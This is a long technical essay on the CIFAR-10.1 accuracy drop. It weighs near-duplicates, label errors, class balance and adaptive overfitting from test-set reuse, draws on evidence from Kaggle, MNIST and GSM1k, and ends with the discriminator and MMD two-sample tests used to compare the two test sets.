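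The ImageNet half of the 2019 study gives some idea of how large such variation can be. Recht and colleagues built three new ImageNet test sets of 10,000 images from the same candidate pool, using different rules for how many annotators had to accept an image. Compared with the original images, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one set, 3.2 points lower on another and 2.1 points higher on the third. Each score's sampling error was at most about one point. But the team varied the rules on purpose, so the 14-point spread shows how much selection can change accuracy. Teams who were all trying to match the original would presumably differ by less.

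Classifiers also do worse on CIFAR-10.2, a later reproduction of CIFAR-10. *Deephys* (2023), which introduces a tool for examining individual units in neural networks, reports accuracy about 10% lower than on the original test set. It also describes many of the misclassified images as mislabelled or difficult, so wrong labels may account for part of the drop. *Accuracy on the Line* found the same close relationship between original and new accuracy as for CIFAR-10.1, with an R² of 0.997.

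If a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set were as likely to be easier than the original as harder, two rebuilt sets would both be harder a quarter of the time. So the second drop is only weak evidence that reproductions tend to be harder. Measuring that tendency properly would take perhaps ten independent teams, each building its own test set from Tiny Images, which has since been withdrawn.

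## Near-duplicates, class balance and labels

An unlucky draw cannot explain the accuracy drop, so either the original scores were too high or the new images differ systematically from the old ones. Possible differences in near-duplicates, class balance, rare keywords and wrong labels are easy to count, and simple arithmetic gives a rough upper limit on how many percentage points of the drop each could explain.

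### Near-duplicates in the original test set

When Recht and colleagues checked the original test set as strictly as the new one, they judged about 800 of its 10,000 images to be near-duplicates of training images. Most classifiers classify 99% to 100% of these correctly, as expected, since most also label every training image correctly.

To see how much this inflates a score, take a classifier with 93% accuracy on the original test set and assume it gets all the near-duplicates right. If a is its accuracy on the other 92% of the images, then:

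0.93 = 0.92 × a + 0.08 × 1

a = 0.85 / 0.92 ≈ 0.924

Without the near-duplicates, the classifier would have scored 92.4%, so they explain about 0.6 points of the 8- or 9-point drop. Near-duplicates would have to make up more than half of the original test images to explain all of VGG-15's drop from 93.0% to 84.9%.

For any classifier, removing 8% of the images, all of which it labelled correctly, multiplies its error rate by 1/0.92, or about 1.09. The actual error rates rose by factors of roughly 1.7 to 3. Near-duplicates explain only 0.14 points of the drop for AutoAugment PyramidNet, which makes few mistakes. Recht and colleagues put the maximum effect at one point, which is slightly too low for the weakest classifiers. Near-duplicates could explain up to 1.5 points of the 15.4-point drop for the random-features classifier that scored 83.3%.

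### A second count, and ciFAIR

Barz and Denzler, in *Do we train on test data?*, counted far fewer. They trained a small neural network on the training images and used its internal features to find each test image's nearest neighbour in the training set. One annotator then went through the pairs, starting with the closest, and sorted them into four groups:

- **Exact duplicates** have almost identical pixels.
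- **Near-duplicates** come from the same camera shot but differ in processing, such as colour, scale or position.
- **Very similar** images come from different shots, and the difference is visible only at a second glance.
- **Different** images fit none of these descriptions.

The annotator stopped after labeling 20 pairs in a row "different", having found 286 test images with a duplicate of some kind in the training set and another 39 with a duplicate elsewhere in the test set. Together these make up 3.25% of the test set. Most were near-duplicates, and none were exact. A 110-layer ResNet classified all 286 correctly.

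Barz and Denzler note that Recht and colleagues' count is more than twice theirs but do not explain the difference. Much of it probably comes from the search methods. Recht and colleagues checked ten neighbours of every test image under each of two similarity measures, while Barz and Denzler checked one neighbour and stopped early, so they would have missed any duplicate further down the list. Whether two photographs show "the same object in the same pose" is also partly subjective.

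Later work confirms that the lower count, 286, was too low. *Watertight Data Splits* (Whitton, 2025), a poster from Los Alamos National Laboratory, combined several measures of similarity and found nearly 200 more duplicates, bringing the known total to 482. The choice of count makes little difference to how much of the accuracy drop near-duplicates explain. For a classifier with 93% accuracy, they explain 0.2 points if there are 286 of them, 0.35 if there are 482 and 0.6 if there are 800.

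Barz and Denzler also built a cleaned test set, ciFAIR-10, by replacing the duplicates with new images from Tiny Images. They followed the original labelling instructions and compared each candidate with its three nearest neighbours in CIFAR-10. Six networks had error rates 0.30 to 0.52 percentage points higher on the cleaned set, and their ranking stayed the same except that two with almost equal scores swapped places.

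That increase is larger than the loss of the duplicates can explain. If Barz and Denzler had simply deleted the 286 images, the ResNet's error rate would have risen from 5.26% to about 5.41%. It actually rose to 5.77%, which is 51 extra mistakes, and these must come from the 325 replacement images. If the network had got all the replaced images right, its error rate on the replacements was about 16%. The same arithmetic works for two other designs that Recht and colleagues also tested:

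| Network | Error on original test set, % | Implied error on ciFAIR replacements, % | Error on CIFAR-10.1, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 5.3 | 16 | 14.8 |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9 | 11 | 10.3 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 3.6 | 12 | 10.0 |

The match is only approximate, because the first two columns describe Barz and Denzler's networks and the last describes Recht and colleagues'. The implied rates also have margins of error of three or four points, since there are only 325 images. Still, a separate team that followed the same instructions and drew on the same leftover pictures seems to have picked images about as hard as those in CIFAR-10.1. This makes it less likely that the difficulty comes from a quirk of Author A and Author B.

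In the ciFAIR experiments, the average loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 0.4 points. The abstract of the journal version, *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2020), mentions a drop in accuracy of 9% to 14% "relative to the original performance", but these percentages describe growth in the error rate. For example, a rise in error from 5.26% to 5.77% is a relative increase of about 10%. *Impact of Data Duplication on Deep Neural Network-Based Image Classifiers* (2025) incorrectly repeats the range as a 9% to 14% drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. If accuracy had fallen that much, duplicates could explain the whole CIFAR-10.1 result.

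### Too few ships and no rare keywords

Ships make up 8% of version v4 instead of 10%, which changes a classifier's overall accuracy by 0.02 times the difference between its accuracy on ships and its average accuracy on the other nine classes. If a classifier were ten points more accurate on ships than on the other classes, the shortage would lower its overall accuracy by 0.2 points.

Recht and colleagues also ran all 34 classifiers on v6, the exactly balanced version. The average score rose by about 0.3 points. AutoAugment PyramidNet stayed at 95.5%, VGG-15 gained 0.1 points, and the weakest random-features classifier gained the most, from 67.9% to 68.7%. The ships alone can hardly explain that last gain, because the classifier's accuracy would have to be 40 points higher on ships than on the other classes, so some of the gain presumably comes from the other images that differ between the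 two versions.

Leaving out the rarest keywords, which cover a little under 5% of CIFAR-10, should have the opposite effect and make the measured drop too small. The effect is 0.05 times the difference in accuracy between common and rare subjects, so if accuracy were ten points lower on rare subjects, the true drop would be half a point larger than measured.

If the rare subjects are easier, leaving them out would explain at most a small part of the drop. Even a classifier with 93% accuracy that got every one of them right would lose only 0.4 points, scoring 92.6% on the remaining images. Version v6, which considers twice as many keywords per class, shows no sign of a large effect either way.

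### Wrong labels

A classifier that correctly recognises the object in a mislabelled test image is marked wrong. More wrong labels in the new test set would therefore lower every score. They would matter most for the best classifiers, which make so few real mistakes that wrong labels can account for a large share of their measured errors.

Two good estimates of the label error rate exist for the original test set. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a neural network to flag 275 images whose labels looked doubtful. They showed each image to five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. This left 54 images, or 0.54% of the test set. For 18 of them, a majority chose the other class suggested to them, and for 4 a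 majority saw neither that class nor the original. The workers reached no majority on the remaining 32, which may be ambiguous pictures rather than labeling mistakes.

The 0.54% is a minimum, since nobody checked the images that the network had not flagged. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) avoids this problem by using CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human votes for every image in the original test set. The most common vote differs from the official label for 0.8% of the images. Guo also found that images missed by all of the strongest classifiers are often mislabeled. The strictest combinations of classifiers left 13 to 36 images that every classifier got wrong, and about half of these had wrong labels.

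People also cite a much higher figure. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected three new labels for each training image from Mechanical Turk workers. Between 17% and 18% of the individual labels disagreed with the official ones, as did 9% of the labels chosen by combining all three. These percentages measure how often the workers were wrong, assuming the official labels are correct, so they don't estimate the errors in CIFAR-10's official labels.

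Nobody appears to have relabelled CIFAR-10.1 systematically, so its error rate is unknown. But we can work out how high it would have to be. AutoAugment PyramidNet scored 98.4% on the original images. If 0.8% of their labels are wrong and it misses all of those, its accuracy on correctly labelled images is 98.4 / 99.2, or about 99.2%. For wrong labels alone to bring this down to 95.5%, the share of wrong labels in the new test set, e, must satisfy:

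(1 − e) × 0.992 = 0.955

e ≈ 0.037

About 3.7% of the new labels, or 75 of the 2,021, would have to be wrong to explain the accuracy drop, more than four times the original rate. Using Northcutt and colleagues' figure of 0.54% for the original rate gives 3.5%, or 70 images. In either case, wrong labels would account for most of the 91 mistakes that AutoAugment PyramidNet made on the new images.

Two checks by Recht and colleagues make it very unlikely that label errors caused the accuracy drop. First, they looked at the new images that every classifier had got wrong, where label errors should be most common, and found the labels correct. This is not independent evidence, because they had chosen those labels themselves. In the second, better check, nine graduate students labelled the hardest images for the classifiers, 115 from the new test set and 500 from the original, in random order and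 without knowing which set an image came from. On average, they agreed with the official label for 78% of the new images and 77% of the original ones.

If the new test set had 70 wrong labels, most of them should be among those 115 images, and the students would have disagreed with more than half of those images' labels. The student who agreed most often with the new labels rejected only about 18. Some of those rejections were probably the student's own mistakes, so 18 is a generous estimate of the number of wrong labels. At Northcutt and colleagues' error rate, we would expect 11 in a set of this size. The 7 extra wrong labels would account for about 0.3 points of the accuracy drop.

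Wrong labels could also contribute to the drop even if they were equally common in both test sets. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks tend to reproduce the original annotators' mistakes. On the images with a clear alternative label, VGG-19 agreed with the corrected labels less often than the smaller VGG-11 did. Reproducing these mistakes raises a network's measured accuracy on the original test set, but may not do so on images that other people labelled. Only 18 original test images are known to have a clear alternative label, so this effect adds at most about 0.2 percentage points to the drop.

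### What is left

The table combines these estimates for the best classifier, a typical one and the weakest. It uses the higher count of near-duplicates and the generous estimate for labels. It sets the effect of rare keywords to zero because leaving them out most likely made the new test set easier. Even for AutoAugment PyramidNet, the remaining drop is nearly five times the standard error, far more than chance could produce.

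| Cause, in points of accuracy | AutoAugment PyramidNet | VGG-15 | Weakest random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured drop | 2.9 | 8.1 | 15.4 |
| Near-duplicates in the original test set | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Class balance, from v6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Rare keywords left out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong labels | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| **Left over** | **2.3** | **6.9** | **12.7** |

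## Overfitting to the original test set through repeated use

The most obvious possible cause of the remaining drop is a decade of reusing the original test set, which could have raised the classifiers' scores on it above their population accuracy.

### How choosing by score inflates a score

Adaptive overfitting is the inflation in test scores that comes from choosing models by their score on the same test set. For example, suppose each of the 10,000 items in a test set is labeled by a coin toss. No method is expected to beat 50% on new items. If a contestant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses, most lists will score about 50%, give or take half a point, but the best will score about 51.6%. All the lists are equally good, so the extra 1.6 points come purely from selection.

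*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to gain far more from the same scores. The contestant discards every list that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote among the rest for each item. About 500 lists remain, and on average each is right on 50.4% of the items. The vote combines these small edges into a list that scores about 57%, though it would still score 50% on fresh items. With 4,000 lists instead of 1,000, the vote would score about 64%, while the best single list would reach only about 51.8%.

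Honest researchers fall in between, because they keep a change to a network if it raised the test score, then try the next change on top of it. Each change they keep brings some real improvement and some luck with these particular images, and the luck can accumulate.

### The argument from the slope

Recht and colleagues conclude that adaptive overfitting is an unlikely explanation for the accuracy drop. Their argument has three premises:

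1. Researchers tuned later classifiers more on the original test set than earlier ones.
2. If this tuning had inflated the scores, part of each advance on the original test set would be illusory, so classifiers would have improved less on the new images than on the old ones.
3. Classifiers improved more on the new images. The fitted line has a slope of 1.69.

AutoAugment PyramidNet beats cuda-convnet by 9.9 percentage points on the original test set and by 18.0 on the new one. If models had severely overfit to the original test set, accuracy on the new images would have levelled off or fallen while the original scores kept rising.

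Recht and colleagues call it natural to assume that later classifiers were tuned more. They cannot check this directly, because nobody recorded how often each team looked at its test score, and their plot compares accuracies rather than dates. The assumption is still plausible because new designs build on ones that were already tuned. A Wide ResNet, for example, is a variation on a ResNet, so it inherits any chance gains on the test set that came from tuning the ResNet. Random features were the best approach before convolutional networks took over, so they should have few of the chance gains that built up over the decade, yet they show the largest accuracy drops.

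The slope is an imperfect sign of overfitting because it also depends on how the new images differ from the old ones. If the new test set has more hard images, better classifiers have more to gain on it, which makes the line steeper and can hide some overfitting. Suppose an early classifier has a population error of 8% on the original distribution and 14% on the new one, while a later classifier has 6% and 10.5%. The error falls by 2 points on the original distribution and by 3.5 on the new one, for a slope of 1.75. Now suppose that tuning has lowered the later classifier's error on the original test set by one point, to 5%. The measured improvement on that test set is then 3 points, and the slope is 3.5 / 3, or about 1.17. The slope is still greater than one, even though a third of the measured improvement comes from overfitting.

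The classifiers lie close to the fitted line, which rules out some of these possibilities. If a few teams had overfitted much more than others with similar scores, their classifiers would lie well below the line, but Recht and colleagues found no clear outliers in 2018. Any hidden overfitting must therefore vary smoothly with accuracy.

The claim that later classifiers improved more on the new images also depends on measuring improvement in percentage points. The best classifiers had the largest ratios of error on the new images to error on the original ones, which could be a sign of more overfitting in later work.

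The smallest drop gives a firmer limit on overfitting than the slope does. It belongs to AutoAugment PyramidNet, the most accurate classifier in the study and one of the newest, and only 2.3 points of it remain unexplained. Unless the new images are easier for this classifier than the old ones, test set reuse cannot have inflated its score by much more than 2.3 points, allowing about a point for sampling error. If VGG-15's designers overfitted no more than AutoAugment's, at least 4.6 of VGG-15's 6.9 unexplained points must have another cause.

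Luck may have less effect on the score of a classifier that makes few mistakes. The standard error of a score on the original test set is about 0.13 points at 98.4% accuracy, 0.26 at 93% and 0.37 at 83%. If overfitting grew in the same proportion, it could account for about 4.7 points of VGG-15's drop and 6.9 points of the weakest classifier's. About 2 and 6 points respectively would still be unexplained, even assuming that reuse caused all that remains of AutoAugment's drop.

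### An equal cost for every classifier

Recht and colleagues concede that reuse could still have added roughly the same number of points to every classifier's accuracy drop. Later classifiers would then still be better than earlier ones, and the overfitting would not be detectable from the ranking or the slope. This could happen if researchers settled early on habits that happened to suit the original test images, such as a way of adjusting colours or a training schedule, and everyone copied them. Recht and colleagues think that testing for this probably requires a new test set drawn truly at random from the original distribution, and no such set exists for CIFAR-10.

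If overfitting contributed equally to every model's accuracy drop, its contribution couldn't be larger than the smallest drop, so it could explain at most about a third of the remaining drop for VGG-15. Two of the team's experiments suggest that the contribution is much smaller.

**Cross-validation.** The original training images come from the same random split as the original test images, but researchers did not normally use them to compare finished classifiers. The five groups of training images that Recht and colleagues held out in their cross-validation experiment can therefore stand in for fresh images:

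| Classifier | Original test set, % | Average of five held-out groups, % | New test set, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-15 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 84.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.7 | 96.2 | 89.7 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 97.3 | 93.0 |

The networks did slightly better on the held-out groups than on the original test images, but they should have done worse if tuning had inflated their original scores. For VGG-15, the difference of 0.2 points has a margin of error of about half a point, so an inflation of more than about 0.3 points would be surprising. The original scores used here differ a little from those in the study's main results, which are 93.0% for VGG-15 and 95.9% for the Wide ResNet. Using the lower of the two original scores for VGG-15 would make overfitting look even less likely.

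This result is stronger the less the held-out groups had influenced earlier design choices. Researchers had all trained on these images, but that is different from choosing a design by how accurately it labels them when they are left out of training. Modern networks usually label all their training images correctly, so training accuracy gives a designer little reason to prefer one good design to another.

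Still, some of the training images have also helped to select designs, because researchers who set aside a validation set usually take it from the training images. Recht and colleagues also used settings that earlier researchers had found to work well when training on these images. But to hide an inflation of several points, researchers would need to have overfitted to all five groups about as strongly as to the test set, and they commonly tuned on the test set itself. The comparison cannot detect the effect of near-duplicates, because they raise scores on the held-out groups too.

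The students also selected the images in the held-out groups, so these groups have the same distribution as the original test set. The networks lose no accuracy on them, but lose 4 to 9 points on images from the new selection.

If the usual settings specifically suited the original test images, other settings should work better on the new ones. Recht and colleagues tested this by re-tuning a second version of VGG. They tried seven learning rates, which set the size of each correction during training, and five amounts of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. They also tried five strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. A full grid of these values has 175 combinations.

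The best combination raised accuracy on the new test set from 85.3% to 85.8%, or about 12 more images classified correctly. Even this overstates the improvement, because the team chose the combination by its score on the same 2,021 images. When they retrained this network with the same settings for another experiment, its score changed by 0.4 points.

The experiment can be read as a small, deliberate attempt at adaptive overfitting. It gained at most 0.6 points on a test set with a fifth as many images as the original, where random variation in accuracy is more than twice as large. But it covered only three settings of one design, whereas a decade of research also changed network architectures and how they use training images. Cross-validation provides stronger evidence about these larger choices because it tests complete designs in their final form.

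### Why reuse may do so little harm

In the worst case for two classes, reusing a test set inflates accuracy by an amount that grows like √(k/n) for k scores on n images, so 100 scores on 10,000 images could inflate it by about ten points. The cross-validation results suggest that the actual inflation is well under one point after far more scores than that. Theorists have offered several explanations for the difference, and all of them could be partly right.

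Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder, a rule for running competitions. The organiser announces a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one point, a contestant who starts at 90% can get at most ten new scores, however many entries they submit. The majority-vote trick fails under this rule because it depends on knowing which of many poor lists were slightly better than the others.

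Under the Ladder, the worst-case error grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3). Increasing the number of entries, k, from a thousand to a million multiplies √k by about 32 but (log k)^(1/3) by only about 1.26. Blum and Hardt note that analysts who only check whether their latest classifier is well above the previous best unknowingly follow the same rule, and Recht and colleagues suggest that the research community may do so too.

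The resemblance is loose, though, because researchers see all their own scores, including the disappointing ones, and some published improvements are only a tenth of a point. The Ladder's guarantee is also weak for a test set of this size. With 1,000 scores, 10,000 images and the constant set to one, it allows an error of about nine points. The Ladder can help explain why reuse need not cause severe overfitting, but not why the inflation would be as small as a few tenths of a point.

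Researchers can test only the classifiers they know how to train. They can change settings such as the learning rate, but no setting lets them change the answer for one particular image without affecting others. Nearly all these classifiers learn from the same training images by similar methods, so they tend to get the same test images wrong.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured how similar they are. They counted how often two classifiers were both right or both wrong about an image. For 66 ImageNet classifiers, this happened on 85% of images for the average pair, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. They also ran an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10. Twenty designs picked at random from the search had an average accuracy of 96.8% and an average similarity of 97.5%. Independent mistakes would give:

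0.968² + 0.032² ≈ 0.938, or 93.8%

On 10,000 images, two such networks therefore differ on about 250 images instead of 620. Only those images can make one network look better than the other by luck, so the standard error of the difference between two equally good networks falls from 0.25 to 0.16 percentage points. Picking the best of many similar networks therefore gains less from luck than picking the best of many independent ones.

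Mania and colleagues also calculated how many classifiers one can test while keeping the risk of a misleading score low. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the standard calculation allows 257,397 classifiers with 75.6% accuracy before the risk that any score is off by more than one percentage point exceeds 5%. Taking the classifiers' similarity into account allows about four times as many. For the CIFAR-10 designs, it allows about ten times as many, and more than 10,000 times as many under the stronger assumption that networks err independently on all images except those that are easy for every network.

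These figures apply to classifiers that a researcher chose before seeing any scores. If each choice depends on earlier scores, the calculation must also include every classifier the researcher would have tried had the scores been different, which is a far larger number. Similarity between classifiers also doesn't remove luck that they all share, but without selection, that luck is only the ordinary sampling error of the original test set, which seldom exceeds half a percentage point.

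Overfitting through repeated use should be harder on CIFAR-10 than on a two-class problem, because learning that an answer is wrong leaves nine possibilities instead of revealing the right one. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt showed that the number of scores needed to inflate accuracy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. By that reasoning, overfitting to CIFAR-10 should take at least five times as many scores.

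The advantage is smaller in practice, because a good classifier often narrows an image down to two classes, such as cat and dog. Feldman and colleagues exploited this when they tried to overfit to ImageNet on purpose. They started from a good classifier's class scores and considered only the few highest-scoring labels for each image. Their best attack gained about 3 points with 5,000 test scores. They doubt that a well-intentioned researcher would carry out such an attack by accident.

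### Fresh data from the same distribution

For other datasets, but not for CIFAR-10, researchers have been able to compare a heavily used test set with unused data from the same source.

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, divides each test set into a public part and a private part, usually at random. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition, and the private scores decide the winner. With a random division there is no distribution gap, so any systematic difference between the two scores is due to adaptive overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 entries each. All four researchers who wrote the CIFAR-10.1 study also worked on this paper.

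Of these competitions, 34 used accuracy as the score. In most of them, public and private accuracy differed by no more than two points on average, and public accuracy was higher about as often as private accuracy. Five had larger differences. The organisers of the competition with the largest difference confirmed that their split of the test data was not properly random, and the other four had very little independent test data. One had a public test set of 90 items, and another had recordings from only seven people.

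Overfitting should be worst among the entries with the highest public scores, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top tenth of entries in the four largest competitions. Two competitions showed little sign of it, including the largest, which had 35,247 entries. In a third, public scores were about a point too high, and in the fourth they were about a point too low. A stricter statistical test found more large differences than chance should produce in most of the four, so mild overfitting probably occurs. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, says its authors were "deeply surprised" that reuse had not been a bigger problem.

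Kaggle is an imperfect stand-in for CIFAR-10 because contestants know that hidden data will decide the winner, which gives them a reason not to tune their models to the public score. CIFAR-10 researchers had no such reason, and they had years instead of months to reuse the test set. Reusing evaluation data can also mislead in other settings. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches that choose a model's settings by validation score, and found some overfitting to that score in about 40% of the runs.

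MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is a closer match because researchers had used its test set for 25 years. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the rest were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) worked out how the creators had processed the original scans, then reconstructed the missing 50,000. As a check, they reconstructed the 10,000 public digits. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, had an error rate of 0.82% on the official versions and 0.81% on the reconstructions, so any differences in processing have almost no effect on the error rate.

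| Classifier | Error on public digits, % | Error on recovered digits, % |
|---|---|---|
| Three nearest neighbours | 2.95 | 3.19 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61 | 2.02 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.80 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Best classifier tested | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Every error rate rose, but by no more than 0.41 points, and the ranking stayed almost the same. Yadav and Bottou conclude that test sets do decay through reuse, but that the decay is "far less severe than feared".

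Even this may overstate the effect of reuse. The nearest-neighbour method labels a digit by finding the most similar training digits, and its main setting is how many of them to use. That leaves little to overfit, yet its error rose by 0.24 points, almost as much as LeNet-5's. The public digits may be a little easier, because they are not a perfectly random sample of the 60,000. Nearly half come from just 48 employees of the US Census Bureau, whose writing is comparatively clean.

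The increases look less negligible as ratios, with error rates on the recovered digits about 1.1 to 1.4 times those on the public ones. If VGG-15's error rate on CIFAR-10 rose by a factor of 1.4, its accuracy would fall by about 3 points. A fall that large would be inconsistent with the cross-validation results, and it would still explain less than half of VGG-15's drop.

Yadav and Bottou also explain why a ranking can stay correct when the scores behind it are no longer accurate. Suppose one classifier gets 200 of 10,000 digits wrong and another gets 170 wrong, including 40 that only the first gets wrong and 10 that only the second gets wrong. We can conclude with 95% confidence that the second is better, even if this is one of 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the margin around the first classifier's 2% error rate is half a percentage point, which is more than the 0.3-point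 difference between the two. The stable ranking on CIFAR-10.1 is therefore weak evidence against the possibility that overfitting inflated every classifier's original score by the same amount.

### Training on the test questions

New test sets do sometimes expose inflated scores. With the CIFAR-10.1 study as a major inspiration, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They commissioned GSM1k, 1,205 new word problems in the style of GSM8k, a widely used arithmetic benchmark that OpenAI released in 2021.

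They did more than Recht and colleagues to check that the new test was no harder than the old one. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two language models from before or outside the period of suspicion, did about equally well on both sets.

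Some 2024 models scored lower on the new problems in GSM1k, by up to 8 points. Nearly all versions of Phi and Mistral, two families of language models, did so. The leading models, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. On CIFAR-10.1, by contrast, every classifier lost accuracy, and the losses followed a smooth line. Models with similar scores on the old problems could have very different drops on GSM1k, which would be expected if developers had treated the benchmark differently.

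The main suspected cause is also different for GSM1k, because language models learn from web text that can include the test questions and their answers. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the original problems. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36, which suggests that some had partly memorised the test.

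Memorisation does not fully explain the overfitting, because Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfitted models, assigned the old problems a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have collected training data that resembled the benchmark, or chosen among saved versions of a model by their benchmark scores. Only choosing by benchmark score is adaptive overfitting. Their experiment does not measure how much each practice contributed.

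Training on test images can reveal far more about a test set than seeing test scores can. The labels of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images amount to about 33,000 bits, and a network trained on them could memorise them all. A test score can take only 10,001 values, so it provides at most about 13 bits, and 100 scores provide at most about 1,300. Apart from near-duplicates, the CIFAR-10 classifiers had no test images in their training data. Their designers learned about the test set mainly through scores.

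## Can the two test sets be told apart?

If neither chance nor reuse explains most of the accuracy drop, the old and new images must come from different distributions. If the distributions were the same, each classifier would score about equally on both test sets, and Recht and colleagues wrote in 2018 that their fitted line rules this out. But that argument relies on classifiers people had tuned on the original test set. Comparing the images themselves is a more direct check.

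### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could come from the same distribution. It uses a number, called the test statistic, that tends to be larger the more the sets differ. For two sets of photographs, this could be the difference in average brightness. Two random halves of the same set will also differ a little, so the tester has to know how large a difference chance alone would produce.

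A permutation test measures this by mixing all the photographs, dealing them at random into two new piles of the original sizes, and computing the difference in brightness again. The tester repeats the shuffle a few hundred times, and the p-value is the share of shuffled differences at least as large as the real one. If the p-value is below a threshold, usually 5%, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are the same.

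The test can reject when the distributions are the same (a Type I error, or false alarm) or fail to reject when they differ (a Type II error, or miss). The tester sets the false-alarm rate by choosing the threshold. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference, which depends on the size of the difference, the number of images and the statistic. For example, a comparison of average brightness cannot distinguish cat images from equally bright dog images. A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence that the distributions match unless the test had a good chance of detecting a difference of the size in question.

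### Training a network to guess the source

The CIFAR-10.1 team made the first attempt to tell the two test sets apart in its 2019 paper. It trained neural networks, called discriminators, to predict whether an image came from the original test set or the new one. The team trained them on 1,600 images from each set and tested them on another 400 from each. It balanced both groups of images across the ten classes so that the networks could not use differences in class frequency to tell the sets apart.

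The team trained ResNets with 32 and 110 layers to tell the two test sets apart. When trained from scratch, the networks were right 50.1% and 50.3% of the time, which is no better than random guessing. Networks that were first trained to classify CIFAR-10 images did slightly better, at 52.9% and 53.1%. The 95% interval for the best result, 49.6% to 56.6%, includes 50%, and the team concluded that the networks could not discriminate well between the sets.

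The interval only narrowly included 50%, though. An accuracy of 53.1% is 425 correct guesses out of 800, and 429 would have been enough to exclude 50%. A network guessing at random would get 425 or more right about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence of a difference, because the 53.1% came from the best of four networks.

### What an 8-point drop guarantees

To judge whether this experiment could have found a shift, we need to know how well the best possible discriminator would do. The accuracy drop gives a lower limit. Let P be the distribution of original images with their labels, and Q the distribution of new ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event:

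TV(P, Q) = the maximum, over all events A, of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. VGG-15 labels an original image correctly with probability of about 0.930 and a new image with probability of about 0.849, so the total variation distance between the two image distributions is at least about 0.081.

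If half the images come from each set, the best possible discriminator has an accuracy of ½ + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance. A distance of 0.081 therefore guarantees only about 54%. One rule that achieves this is to guess "original" when VGG-15 classifies the image correctly and "new" when it doesn't. This rule is correct for 93.0% of the original images and 15.1% of the new ones, which averages to about 54%.

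An 8-point drop, though large for a classifier, is therefore hard for a discriminator to detect. With 800 held-out images, a discriminator whose true accuracy is 54% would get 432 right on average, with a standard deviation of 14. It needs 429 for a significant result, so it would fall short in about four trials out of ten. Raising its chance of success to 95% would take about 2,000 held-out images, half of them from CIFAR-10.1, which would leave only half of CIFAR-10.1 for training.

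A larger accuracy drop implies a larger minimum distance between the two test distributions. The weakest random-features classifier lost 15.4 points, so the distance is probably at least 0.154 and an ideal discriminator should reach about 58% accuracy. With 800 images, it would almost never miss the difference. The trained networks were evidently far from ideal, which is unsurprising. To apply the VGG-15 rule, for example, a discriminator has to know the correct label of every image that VGG-15 gets wrong. It therefore has to be a better classifier than VGG-15, and 3,200 images without class labels are not enough to learn that from scratch.

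One assumption behind these guarantees is that the original scores are fair measurements, which the cross-validation results support. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* makes the same point in a footnote: if the classifiers are independent of the original test images, the joint distributions of images and labels certainly differ.

Another assumption is that both teams of annotators would give any picture the same label. The total variation distance above is between images with labels, whereas the discriminators were given only the images. If the assumption holds, the labels add no information and the distance is the same without them. But if the two teams had accepted exactly the same kinds of picture and disagreed about which blurry ones were cats and which were dogs, accuracy could fall even though no discriminator could tell the images apart. The blind relabelling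 by nine students suggests that such disagreements explain little of the drop, so the assumption is probably close to true.

### Comparing average similarities

Later tests mostly use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which compares how similar images are within each set and across the two. It requires a kernel, a function k(x, y) that gives a similarity score to any two images. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

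k(x, y) = exp(−d(x, y)² / 2w²)

Here d is the L2 distance between the images' pixel values and w is the kernel's width. Identical images have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as d grows. If w is too small, the similarity is close to 0 for every pair of different images, and if w is too large, it is close to 1 for every pair.

The squared MMD combines three averages:

MMD² = average k for two original images + average k for two new images − 2 × average k for one of each

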